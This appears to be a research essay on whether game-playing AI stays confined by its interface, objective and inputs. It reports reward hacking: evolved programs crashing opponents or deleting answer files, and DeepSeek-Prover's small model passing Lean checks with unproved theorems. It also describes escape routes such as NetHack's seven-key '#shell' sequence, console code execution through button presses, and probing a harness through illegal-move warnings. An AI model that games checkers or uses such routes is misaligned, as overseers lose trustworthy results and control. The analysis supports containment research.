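AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and professionals have played differently since. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After 2016–17, they made better decisions and played more new moves. Memorising the programs' moves does not fully explain the improvement.

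The study compares one period with another, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed. Other work supports the link. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, a news item about a study of nearly 750,000 professional moves, reports that players made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by a Go program. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of human moves before and after AlphaGo, found that seeing an AI's reasoning appears to improve people's play. That suggests some of the influence came through software that shows players a program's analysis, which gives them more information than the moves alone.

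AlphaGo chose each move by its estimate of the chance of winning the game in progress, not to change how people play Go. In a causal diagram, arrows lead from AlphaGo's moves to the published games and then to the habits of professional players, but no arrow leads from those habits to AlphaGo's score. The change in human Go is a side effect in the sense that Everitt and colleagues use, since AlphaGo had the means to cause it but no incentive to.

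AlphaGo's influence on professional players is awkward for both explanations of why game programs stay on the board. The interface did not block this influence, because every move that caused it was legal. The planner did not confine AlphaGo either, if confinement means having no effect outside the domain, because AlphaGo affected people even though its objective left them out. The objective did keep the influence undirected, because training never selected moves for how they would influence players. The influence was a side effect of strong play. It seems to have been good for the players, but nothing in the training ensured this.

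A different training signal would remove that protection without changing the interface. Suppose a company offered a Go program as an app and trained it on how many more games each user went on to play. The program would have the same moves and the same mask, but its moves could now affect its training score through the user's mood. Training could then favour whatever kept people playing, such as letting a beginner win a close game when they were about to give up.

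## Why a short list of moves is not the same as limited effects

Premise 1 limits which outputs have any effect, and premise 2 limits what those effects are. Either can fail without the other. An agent that has only a shell satisfies premise 1 fairly well, because it can only type commands, but premise 2 fails because a single command can delete a folder or send a file to another computer. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is closer to the opposite case. The game keeps running while a player thinks, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar acts with a delay that comes partly from its own computation. Like a chess program's thinking time, this delay affects the game without being on any list of outputs, so strictly speaking it breaks premise 1, though harmlessly.

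### Counting the actions

The MIRI employee who defended the interface argument attributed the safety of chess programs to their very small action space. A short list of moves is easier to check, but its length is almost useless for judging what those moves can do.

| System | Choices at one step | What carries out the choice |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games | 96 keys, plus the mouse | Whatever program receives the key presses |
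| AlphaZero at chess | 4,672 | The chess program |
| A large language model | Very roughly 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) | The harness |
| OpenAI Five at Dota 2 | Up to 1,837,080 | The Dota 2 game engine |
| AlphaStar at StarCraft II | About 10²⁶ | The StarCraft II game engine |

OpenAI Five is a program that OpenAI trained to play Dota 2, a battle game for two teams. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner and colleagues (2019) multiply 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 to get about 1.8 million combinations. The 30 is the largest number of basic actions the program can choose among, the 4 is the number of delays it can choose before acting (zero to three frames), and the other two factors cover where the action is aimed. Most of the combinations are useless at any given moment. Buying an item requires enough gold, as Huang and Ontañón point out, and an action aimed at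 an invalid target does nothing. None of the combinations affects anything outside Dota, because each is an order that the game engine either carries out or ignores.

People normally play Dota with a mouse and keyboard, but OpenAI's program chose from a list of the game's own orders. That list was far longer than a keyboard's hundred or so keys, yet its possible effects were much narrower, because a keyboard can operate everything on a computer, including Dota.

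AlphaStar has so many possible actions because each one combines an order type (there are several hundred), any subset of the program's units, a target, and the time at which to look at the game again. A player with 50 units has 2⁵⁰ subsets to choose from, about 10¹⁵. Possibilities also multiply with each press on a keyboard, and there are more possible sequences of 14 presses on 96 keys than there are AlphaStar actions.

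Two actions are enough to do anything a computer can do. Suppose a system can output only 0 or 1 at each step, and other software saves the digits to a file and runs it as a program. Eight steps give one character, so a short command takes a few dozen steps and a long program takes a few million. That system is not confined, although its list of moves is about 2,300 times shorter than AlphaZero's list for chess.

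### Fixed and free actions, closed and open effects

A system may pick from a fixed list or write free-form text. Separately, its effects may be closed, meaning they stay inside the game or other domain, or open. All four combinations exist.

| | Closed effects | Open effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed list of actions** | Chess program: picks a move, and the board changes | Recommender system: picks an item from a catalogue, and the viewer's tastes may change |
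| **Free text** | Text adventure: types any sentence, and the story moves on or the game rejects the sentence | Shell: types any command, and the computer runs it |

Chess belongs in its cell for the reasons already given, subject to the exceptions for human opponents and spectators.

A text adventure is a game in which the player reads descriptions of places and types what to do next. Zork, one of the best known, begins outside a house with a mailbox, and typing "open mailbox" reveals a leaflet. Researchers train and test programs on such games with tools such as TextWorld, which generates new games, and Jericho, which connects programs to existing ones. The player can type anything. If the game recognizes 700 words, 240 billion four-word commands are possible, not counting input the game doesn't recognize.

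The parser, which turns a typed sentence into one of the game's own commands, keeps the effects closed. If P is the parser and x is the typed text, then P(x) is either a command the game knows or an error, and an error leaves the state unchanged. The next state, T(s, P(x)), is therefore in S for any x, so the closure proof holds even with an infinite action set. If someone types a shell command for deleting a folder, the game replies that it doesn't know the word. This assumes that the parser has no faults, just as the proof for chess assumes that the game program has none.

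Like Zork, a shell has a parser that rejects most strings, and it is if anything stricter about spelling. The two differ in what happens after the parser accepts the text. Zork changes a record of where the leaflet is, whereas a shell starts a program, which may read or delete the user's files or open a network connection. The player can also write a new program and start that. This difference does not come from the freedom of the text or the strictness of the parser.

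### A recommender with two videos

A recommender system chooses which video, post or product a user sees next. It picks from a catalogue that other people filled, so premise 1 holds about as well as it does in chess, but its choices affect the world through the person who sees them.

The smallest possible example has a catalogue of two kinds of video, politics and sport. All the numbers here are invented. The user always clicks on a sports video with probability 0.5. The user clicks on a political video with probability p, which starts at 0.3, and every political video the user sees closes 2% of the gap between p and 1:

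p ← p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

After 100 political videos, p is 1 − 0.7 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.91. The table compares the expected clicks from showing only one kind of video.

| Number of videos shown | Expected clicks, all sport | Expected clicks, all politics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 69.6 |

A system that can show a user only sport or political videos has the same two actions whether it maximises clicks over the next ten videos or the next 100. Over ten, it shows sport. Over 100, it shows politics from the start, accepting fewer clicks at first, and ends with a user who clicks on nine political videos out of ten. Mixing the two kinds doesn't do better in either case.

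A recommender system can get more clicks by changing the user's tastes, as in the website example of Everitt and colleagues. Whether this raises its total depends on the time horizon over which it counts clicks. A recommender with a short horizon may also change people's tastes, but only as a by-product.

The incentive to shift preferences is much easier to establish than how far real recommender systems shift them. If a user clicks on more and more political videos, the videos may have changed the user's preferences, or the system may have found out what the user already liked. The company's record of clicks looks the same either way. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as randomly assigning people to different feeds and then asking them about their interests outside the feed. The example in the table shows only that a short catalogue does not protect against such shifts,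 not that they are large.

### Playing games with a keyboard and mouse

The contrast between OpenAI Five and a human Dota player now matters in practice, because newer agents play games the way people do. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent built on the language model Gemini that plays three-dimensional video games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. The agent receives video frames of the screen and an instruction in words. It can press 96 standard keys, click the mouse and move it in small steps, a set of actions designed to imitate what a person can do at a computer.

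SIMA 2 is also a good illustration of how slippery the phrase "action set" is. The underlying model writes text, token by token. The SIMA Team trained it to use a fixed format, which ordinary software then converts into key presses and mouse commands. Counted at the model, the choices at each step number as many as the tokens in Gemini's vocabulary. Counted after the conversion, they are 96 keys and a mouse. Counted inside the game, they are whatever the keys happen to do there: jump, dig, open a menu. Sutton and Barto allow the boundary between agent and environment to go in any of these places, and the agent's effects on the world are the same wherever one draws it. (SIMA 2 can also reply to its user in words, so the keys are not its only output.)

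The effects of a key press depend on what receives it. The SIMA Team also ran the agent in worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that invents a scene and redraws it as the player moves. There, a key press is an input to a neural network that returns new pictures. The scenes look like photographs of real places, but there is no desktop behind them for the agent to reach. A commercial game is an ordinary program running on an operating system alongside other programs. If the harness passes key presses only to the game, their effects stay within what the game can do. If it passes them to the operating system, then on a typical Windows machine holding Alt and pressing Tab brings another window to the front, and the keys that steered the game character can now type into an email, even though the list of moves is the same.

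The SIMA Team calls its games a "scalable and safe testbed" and hopes that the skills will eventually transfer to robots. The description is fair as long as "safe" refers to the games and the way the agent is connected to them. The action set adds little safety, and the planner adds less than AlphaZero's did. AlphaZero would issue effectively random commands if it were connected to a shell, whereas SIMA 2 starts from a general model. The SIMA Team mixed non-game data into the training to preserve that model's existing abilities, such as understanding images, reasoning and holding a conversation. SIMA 2 would presumably recognise an email program if one appeared on its screen. How competently it would use one is less clear, because its keyboard training came from games.

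### A game with a shell command

NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s, has a command that takes players out of the game. Players type single characters, such as "s" to search for hidden doors, "e" to eat something and "h" to step west. The official guidebook for version 3.6 also lists "!", described as "Escape to a shell", and a longer form, "#shell". According to a comment in *sysconf*, the game's settings file in Debian Linux, the command lets players leave the game temporarily and return by typing "exit", but inexperienced players sometimes press the key by accident and don't know how to get back.

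Those players had no plan to leave. Their accident is a small, real example of the bank-transfer thought experiment, in which the planner is working on the game while the interface does something else.

Küttler and colleagues turned NetHack into a test for learning programs, which they present in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020). Their software defines 98 actions: 16 for movement and 82 commands. The list leaves out "!" and also Ctrl-Z, which suspends the game and can likewise drop the player into a shell. They mark 76 of the 98 as useful for training. (The language-model agents in *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) play a harder version of the task with 121 actions.)

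NetHack's list of 98 moves includes "#", which introduces the game's longer commands. The list also has "s", "h", "e" and "l", which normally mean search, west, eat and east, and the code for the Enter key, which normally brings up the next message. After a "#", NetHack reads letters as the name of a command. Seven moves in the right order therefore spell "#shell" and confirm it, though none of them looks dangerous on its own.

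The proposal to generate all of a system's outputs in advance and check each one is weak here because the effect of a key depends on the state in which the player presses it. An inspector who tried the 98 actions one at a time at the start of a game would see a character eat, search and walk about, but not what the same keys do in other states. Küttler and colleagues give a milder example: "S" saves the game and quits, but in a menu it may stand for an object the character is carrying. The agent may not know which state it is in. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, describes set-ups in which agents cannot see the menus they open, so an agent may try to act in the dungeon and instead press keys in a menu it opened by mistake.

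Leaving out "!" does make a large difference to a player who presses keys at random. With "!" as a ninety-ninth action, such a player would press it after about 99 presses on average, which takes less than a hundredth of a second at the roughly 14,400 steps per second the environment ran at on a laptop. Typing the seven-key sequence by chance takes 98⁷ presses on average, about 87 trillion, or roughly 190 years at the same speed. A planner that knows the guidebook needs seven presses. Shortening the list therefore protects against accidents but does very little against a competent player, even though the interface argument was supposed to hold regardless of the player's competence.

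None of this establishes that an agent in the learning environment can open a shell. According to the guidebook, the available "#" commands depend on the features with which the game was compiled, that is, turned from source code into a runnable program. A setting named SHELLERS also lists the users who may use the shell escape, and if the administrator leaves it unset, a default built into the game applies. Whether the seven keys do anything therefore depends on the build and its settings, and cannot be learned from the 98 actions alone.

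### What premise 2 requires

In the notation of the closure proof, where G updates e, the state of everything outside the game, premise 2 is true if, for every state s that play can reach and every action a available in s:

- T(s, a) is in S.
- G(e, s, a) is the same whatever s and a are.

The size of the action set is not part of these conditions. They are demanding because they cover "every state that play can reach". In NetHack, checking each of the 98 keys once is not enough, because the keys mean something else when a command is half-typed or a menu is open. The property is easier to establish for a chess program, which looks up the chosen entry and updates the board in the same way at every position, so a programmer can confirm it by reading a few functions. For NetHack, the programmer would have to read the source code of a large game, together with its settings.

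NetHack fails the second condition even without a shell. According to the guidebook, whenever a character takes the stairs, the game saves the level they left to a file on disk. A player can also engrave a message of their choice on the dungeon floor, so ordinary moves can put chosen text into a file. A planner could predict and control this outside effect, so NetHack also fails the weaker version of premise 2. The effect is harmless as long as only the game reads the file.

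One game can also save data that a later game reads. When a character dies, NetHack may save the level, with the character's ghost and belongings, for a later player to discover. Küttler and colleagues switched these "bones files" off because agents that came across the remains of earlier agents made the results more variable. The change also stopped one game from affecting the next in this way.

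For a real program, premise 2 has to be a claim about the software that carries out the actions and about everything that reads what this software writes. Compiling NetHack without the shell command stops every player from reaching a shell through it, including one who has memorised the guidebook. Removing "!" from the list of actions leaves the command in the program, and any other key sequence that reaches it will still work.

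## Legal moves that exploit faults in the game's software

NetHack's guidebook documents its shell command, so anyone who reads the guidebook and the settings file can find it. A software fault can also let players bypass a game's rules, but it is undocumented because nobody intended it.

The closure proof is about the rulebook's transition function T. What runs on the computer is a program, M, which takes the contents of the machine's memory, m, and an action, a, and produces new contents. Write φ(m) for the game position that those contents represent. The program follows the rules if

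φ(M(m, a)) = T(φ(m), a)

for every m that play can reach and every legal a. The proof applies to the machine only as long as this equation holds. A fault is a reachable m and a legal a for which it fails. An evolutionary algorithm, a group of video-game enthusiasts and the training of a language model have all come across such pairs.

### A distant square in five-in-a-row

In 1997, students in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the story among other first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs. Most entries used search, but one was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many variants of a network and builds each new generation from those that score best.

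The network took in the board and output the coordinates of a square. Its output units used an exponential function to cover a wide range of coordinates. If such a unit raises e to the power of its input, an input of 2 gives about 7 and an input of 9 gives about 8,100. The network could therefore output squares extremely far from the other stones, and networks that did so on their first move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the new stone, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match. At one byte per square, a board 8,192 squares on a side takes 64 megabytes, more than most personal computers had in 1997.

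On an infinite board a distant square is as legal as a near one, although Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent". The fault lay in how the opponents stored the board, not in the rules. A program that kept a list of the stones would have needed only a few extra bytes to record a distant move.

Nobody was looking for this fault. The algorithm selected networks for winning, and a forfeit counted as a win. The distant move stopped the opponents' programs from running, so the algorithm favoured it, even though nothing in the network represented computer memory. A causal diagram of the kind Everitt and colleagues draw would include a path the students had not thought of, from the move through the opponent's memory to the score.

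Legal moves that exploit software faults weaken the claim that a planner stays within the game because its model contains nothing else. Training on wins can lead a system to exploit a fault it cannot describe. If a fault in AlphaZero's scoring software gave the win to whoever played a certain legal sequence, self-play would teach the network to rate highly the positions leading to it, and the search would steer towards them. If the search used the same faulty code to score the lines it simulates, it would find the sequence directly, as another way to win.

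Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions partly for being surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but the anecdotes come from very different programs. In one, an algorithm evolved controllers for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Some controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In another, the evolved objects were themselves computer programs, scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which the test gave perfect scores to that program and all its rivals. It could do so because running a program can change files on disk, which placing a stone on a board normally cannot do.

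### Button presses that became a program

Super Mario World is a 1990s platform game for the Super Nintendo console. Enthusiasts make "tool-assisted" runs of such games on an emulator, software that imitates the console and lets them slow the game down, advance it one frame at a time and return to saved points. The finished run is a list of the buttons pressed in each frame, and a device that plugs in like a controller can replay the list on a real console.

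*Masterjun's SNES Super Mario World "arbitrary code execution, playaround" in 02:25.19* (Masterjun, 2014) is a run in which the console eventually executes programs entered as button presses. This is possible because a console stores both processor instructions and data, such as the position of a turtle, as numbers, and nothing in a number marks which kind it is. The processor executes whatever it finds at the address it has been sent to.

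Super Mario World looks up the address of a routine for each kind of moving object. In the run, Masterjun used a series of glitches to create an object of a kind that the game does not use, so the lookup gave a wrong address. The processor jumped into data about the objects on screen, which Masterjun had arranged beforehand by moving those objects around. It executed that data as instructions, which sent it on to the place where the console records which buttons are down. From then on, it executed the button presses as instructions.

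Each controller supplies 16 bits, or two bytes, per reading. With eight controllers and three readings per frame, the run could enter 48 bytes per frame, about 2,900 bytes per second. Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter recall in *Pokémon Plays Twitch* that at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity event in 2014, the team used a replay device on a real console to program two other games, Snake and Pong, into Super Mario World without changing the set of available buttons.

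People deliberately searched for this fault, using detailed knowledge of the game's code. At first, exploiting it helped players win. An earlier run by Masterjun used the same opening, about 100 seconds long, to jump straight to the ending, and it held the record for the fastest completion. The 2014 run never finishes the game and was made to entertain an audience. The exploit affected the whole console but nothing beyond it, because the console wasn't connected to anything else it could control.

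A year later, Cecil and colleagues took over a Super Nintendo through a Pokémon Red cartridge and wrote a chat program that displayed live messages from the streaming site Twitch. How far a takeover reaches depends on what is plugged into the machine, and here a computer fed the messages to the console through the device that posed as a controller.

Selecting for wins would have been a poor way to find Masterjun's opening, which lasts about 6,000 frames at 60 frames per second, because most of its setup brings no reward until the end. In five-in-a-row, by contrast, one strange move won the game at once, so an algorithm that tried enough moves would find it. Long exploits like Masterjun's mostly need a planner that knows the software, as does typing out NetHack's shell command.

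### Proofs that Lean accepted without checking

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A fairly small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each proof and accepts the theorem only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Proving a theorem can be treated as a game in which the position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is a proof step, and the player wins when the list is empty.

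DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a language model to play this game. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that writes a whole proof at once. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 attempts at each problem, and an attempt earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set taken from an American university mathematics competition. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 that the larger one missed. Under the heading "skill discovery", Ren and colleagues noted that the small model often used Cardinal.toNat, a library function that turns the size of a set into an ordinary number.

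DeepSeek printed two examples of this skill, and neither was a proof. Readers pointed this out within a day in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) opened on the Lean community's chat server. Both examples contained "apply?", a command that searches the library for useful steps and prints suggestions. If none of them completes the proof, the command fills the gap with a placeholder called "sorry", and Lean normally warns that the theorem is unproved. DeepSeek's test used Lean 4.9.0, which gave no warning in these cases.

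Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the silence to two faults that combined:

- "apply?" inserted a type of placeholder that tells Lean an error has already been reported. Lean therefore held back any later error message that mentioned the placeholder. But "apply?" had not reported an error.
- The false proofs also contained an expression, such as Cardinal.toNat, that caused an unrelated technical error. This error stopped Lean before it recorded the theorem and before it gave the usual warning. Its own message mentioned the placeholder, so Lean held that back too.

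The result was a file that contained no proven theorem and produced no complaint.

Participants in Jiang's thread identified three such proofs: the two printed examples and one of the 439 DeepSeek published for miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems. DeepSeek later revised its paper. According to Jiang's thread, the new version acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and states that the larger model's outputs do not show this behaviour. DeepSeek also withdrew the false miniF2F proof and lowered one entry in a table of the larger model's results from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. One participant concluded from this change that the larger model had probably written the false proof.

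The main PutnamBench result changed only slightly. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, re-checked the larger model's 49 proofs, and all of them passed. But two of the problems had mistakes in their Lean statements that made them much easier than intended, and correcting the statements reduced the count to 47. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which describes a later prover that solves 86 problems, uses 47 for comparison.

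It is harder to say whether the model had learned to exploit the bug. Zhu first thought it was a coincidence, then changed his mind because the small model used Cardinal.toNat for no apparent mathematical reason. Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version, said he had not seen "apply?" in its proofs. He also expected the new version to use the same test as the old one, which read Lean's warning messages. If so, training gave a false proof the same reward as a real one. But only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs used the trick, though it would work on almost any problem. Most likely, the model found the trick by chance and training had only begun to reinforce it.

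The effect appeared in DeepSeek's test results and therefore in its paper. It could have gone further, because a Lean file can contain ordinary programs as well as proofs. One participant pointed out that a model could write Lean code that runs commands on the computer to make the test program report success every time. None of the three proofs did this, but the rules of the proof game would not prevent it. Prevention depends on whatever runs the file, such as a sandbox, which could itself fail.

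### Why Lean's developers called it an interface bug

Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, described the fault in Zhu's thread as a "user interface bug (dropped error message)". It was not a soundness bug, in which the kernel accepts a false theorem, because the kernel had accepted nothing. Morrison showed that a file could appear to prove "False", from which every other statement follows, but that the next line could not use the result because Lean had no record of it. Morrison compared this to redefining the word "theorem" to do nothing, so that Lean would accept any theorem and record none. On this view, whoever runs an AI system should confirm that Lean has recorded the theorem the system claims to have proved.

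Jason Rute, an AI researcher in the same discussion, thought this was too lenient toward Lean. He argued that most people do not run a separate checker and that Lean should provide one that is easy to use. Both points are fair, because the kernel worked correctly throughout, but the referee in DeepSeek's game was a different program that read Lean's messages and counted the absence of any as a win.

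Several other checks would also have missed the fault. The table shows each check's result for a false proof of this kind in Lean 4.9.0.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The code editor | No errors or warnings |
| Building the whole project | Success |
| lean4checker, which runs recorded theorems through the kernel again | No complaint |
| Asking Lean which axioms the theorem depends on | Unknown theorem |
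| An autograder for students' homework | Theorem not found in the submission |
| SafeVerify, a tool that compares a proof with the required statement | Theorem not found in the submission |

The lean4checker program probably passed the file because it checks the theorems it finds, and this one was missing. The autograder and SafeVerify detected the fault because they start with a list of what the file is supposed to prove. Lean 4.13.0 had already fixed this form of the bug, but Zhu found a variant that still worked in the newest version, and the developers fixed that too.

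### Faults in the kernel itself

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel within a week. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, credit Patrick Hulin with finding the first "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol", an OpenAI model. A malicious program inside a Lean file could use this bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False, or of anything else. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted, according to the notes. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

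The second bug was worse because a malicious program could exploit it even when the user ran comparator. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Ramana Kumar found that the kernel handled one kind of type definition incompletely and skipped part of its checking. Nanoda, a separate program that checks Lean proofs, did not have this bug but had one of its own, and Kumar demonstrated that one proof could exploit both. Someone else had independently reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had only just fixed it, so *Lean 4.32.2* advises users to upgrade both Lean and nanoda.

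People found these two faults, and the notes do not mention any training run that rewarded exploiting them. The faults could still affect much of mathematics, because accepting a single proof of False makes every statement provable. A machine that reports only whether statements are provable would have the same fault as its checker.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which showed the proof checker Lean 4.33.1 accepting a very short, bogus proof of that theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had announced a formal proof of the same theorem that runs to 13 million lines. Nobody can read that many lines carefully, so people who rely on the proof are relying on the checker.

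### Small rule engines and second checkers

Chess programs may be less prone to such faults, because a board game's rules take little code and a second, independent program can check that code. Tic-tac-toe has 19,683 arrangements of the board and nine squares, so a computer can test all 177,147 pairs of position and move almost instantly. Nobody can do the same for chess, but programmers can count every sequence of moves up to some length and compare the totals from different programs. From the starting position there are 8,902 sequences of three moves and 197,281 of four, counting each side's move separately. A mistake in the code for castling or capturing usually produces a wrong total at some length.

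A fixed board also excludes the fault in five-in-a-row. That game's rules are as simple as those of chess, but a player can name a square at any distance, so the memory needed to store the board has no limit. AlphaZero's 4,672 entries all refer to the same 64 squares. A short list of moves helps here because it keeps the machine's own states few and regular enough to test. Super Mario World also has few possible inputs, but many objects interact in its memory, and Masterjun's opening depended on combinations that the game's programmers had presumably never tried.

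The Lean cases partly support the claim that independent checkers catch most faults. SafeVerify flagged the false miniF2F proof and passed the other 438, though one needed a machine with more memory. It also confirmed all 49 PutnamBench proofs. The first kernel bug did not affect Comparator, and nanoda did not have the second.

A second check helps only if it can fail in different ways from the first. When one participant in Jiang's thread re-ran DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.9.0, he at first reported no problems because he too relied on messages that Lean had failed to print. The axiom check exposes the false proofs in Lean 4.9.0, but a new bug in Lean 4.19.0 made it report that an unfinished proof depended on no axioms, although Lean did print an error elsewhere. No proof checker would have caught the two faulty PutnamBench statements, because their proofs were correct. Tsoukalas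 found the mistakes by comparing the Lean statements with the problems in ordinary language.

Kumar's proof is the most serious objection because it exploited two unrelated bugs at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated and the bad proofs arise by accident, both checkers will accept about one bad proof in a million. But someone who knows both faults can write a proof that triggers them together, and both checkers will accept it every time. Multiplying the error rates is therefore reasonable only for accidental errors or for a planner that is not looking for faults.

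A planner that knew of such faults would still have far fewer ways to exploit them in chess than in Lean. An author of Lean proofs can write any text, including programs, and tailor it to each checker's weakness. A chess planner would need a single legal sequence of moves that triggers a fault in the game program and also gets past the second program that checks it. If both programs are short and well tested, there may be no such sequence.

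## What closed inputs keep out and what a model already knows

A planner can find a legal sequence of moves that triggers a fault only if it knows something about the software or gets lucky. Premise 3 of the interface argument, that the planner's inputs carry only game states, is supposed to keep it ignorant of the software. Because no physical machine strictly satisfies premise 2, it matters what a planner with closed inputs can find out and what it knew before the game began.

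### Facts that never reach the board

To steer something deliberately, a planner usually needs a model that includes it and inputs that vary with it. Without them, the planner cannot tell whether its efforts are working. AlphaZero has no such model or inputs for its opponent's identity, the machine it runs on, or the existence of people.

AlphaZero's input grids contain little outside information. The rules determine each new position from the previous one and the move played, so the only thing AlphaZero could not have worked out for itself is which move the opponent chose. If the opponent has 32 legal moves, all equally likely, the choice carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits, as much as five yes-or-no answers. Forty such moves carry 200 bits, or 25 bytes. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the same program, so its moves add no outside information. Barring a hardware error, AlphaZero's 44 million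 training games followed entirely from the rules, the network's starting numbers and random draws.

Against an outside opponent, 200 bits could still carry useful information, since 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Moves also reflect a player's strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner blunders on one move in five and a master on one in 50. If a planner starts with even odds between the two, then after ten moves without a blunder it should assign a master about 7.6 times the probability of a beginner, since (0.98/0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 7.6.

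AlphaZero does not infer from an opponent's moves whether the opponent is a beginner or a master, because its training never distinguished the two. The commenter who said AlphaGo would learn almost nothing about its opponent from the opponent's moves was probably right, but at least as much because of AlphaGo's limits as because the moves carry little information.

### Knowledge that arrives before the game

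A large language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including discussions of chess servers, famous players and operating systems. If its harness sends it only chess positions, its inputs during play are about as limited as AlphaZero's, but its moves still depend on what it learned in training. Each move is a function f(θ, h) of its trained parameters θ and the game so far, h, and Premise 3 limits only h.

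Training cannot teach a model the details of the current session, such as who is playing or how an administrator has configured the server. But much of the knowledge a planner would need to exploit a gap in premise 2 is general. For example, NetHack's guidebook is public, so a language model may have learned from it that "#shell" opens a shell.

A planner with exact knowledge of its software might need no inputs. For example, a replay device can take over a real Super Nintendo without receiving anything from the screen, although Masterjun needed an emulator's screen to work out the button presses. Closing the inputs therefore protects against a planner that would have to learn about its machine while playing, but not against one that already has an accurate description of it.

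A language model behind an interface that accepts only moves is the closest real counterpart to the first thought experiment's planner, which has a detailed model of human beings. The match is imperfect because language models play chess much worse than AlphaZero and nobody has given them the objective of acquiring computers.

### How a language model plays in Game Arena

In August 2025, Google and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, opened Game Arena, where language models play one another at chess and other games. The harnesses there also enforce the rules, according to Google's announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

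In Kaggle's instructions for writing such a harness, the software builds a prompt each turn from the rules of the game, the current position, the moves so far, the side the model is playing and the format for its answer. The model replies in text, and the software checks the move against the list of legal moves. If the move is illegal, the model gets another try, with a note added to the prompt about what went wrong.

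The instructions advise against listing the legal moves in the prompt, because a list makes the prompt longer and encourages the model to pick from it mechanically. The harness in Game Reasoning Arena's *Game Loop & Environment Design*, by contrast, sends the legal moves along with the position, and the model answers with a number.

An illegal choice has different consequences for the player in different systems, but none of them lets it change the board.

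| System | What happens to an illegal move |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The mask gives it zero probability, so the program never plays it |
| The chess environment in PettingZoo, a library of games for training programs | The game ends, and the player who made the move scores −1 |
| Kaggle's framework | The model gets a warning and another try |

Language models need this filter more than one might expect. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the games that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, lost in Game Arena's chess competition. Despite its knowledge of chess, the model needed the harness to keep its answers within the list of legal moves.

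Lou and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own legality checkers for 145 text-based games, after removing hints about available moves from some of them. The model wrote a program, received feedback from the game on which moves were illegal, and revised the program until the errors stopped. In test runs on every game, the finished checkers allowed no illegal moves. Chess was among the games that took the most attempts. On 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checkers won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

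Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported in February that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings on the platform, well above the Gemini 2.5 generation. Their written reasoning used familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero had to learn whatever it knows about these ideas by playing itself, while a language model can learn them from its training text.

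### What the matches say about confinement

Google designed these matches to measure reasoning and planning, so they are only weak evidence about confinement. The models were told to play chess and were scored on their chess. The matches would have tested the interface only if a model had tried to get past it, and neither Google nor Lou and colleagues mention any such attempt or say they looked for one. If a model had replied with a shell command, the harness would presumably have treated it as another illegal move.

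The matches show that a general model can be limited to a narrow interface and remain useful, at least for playing games. But this interface is less closed than AlphaZero's. Its prompts are in English, and a model warned about an illegal move can infer that some software checks its answers. A planner interested in that software could submit odd replies and learn from the warnings, though an illegal move can cost it the game. AlphaZero gets no such feedback, because its mask acts after the network has finished and sends nothing back to it. The output is also less restricted, since Game Arena shows spectators the models' reasoning as well as their moves.

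The game also affects how closed the inputs are. In February 2026, Game Arena added Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies by talking to one another. Kelly describes games as "controlled sandbox environments" for studying the safety of agents, and Werewolf lets researchers observe deception without real victims. But each player's input includes text written by other players, so premise 3 doesn't hold even approximately in this game. A player could insert an instruction into its messages to the others, an attack known as prompt injection.

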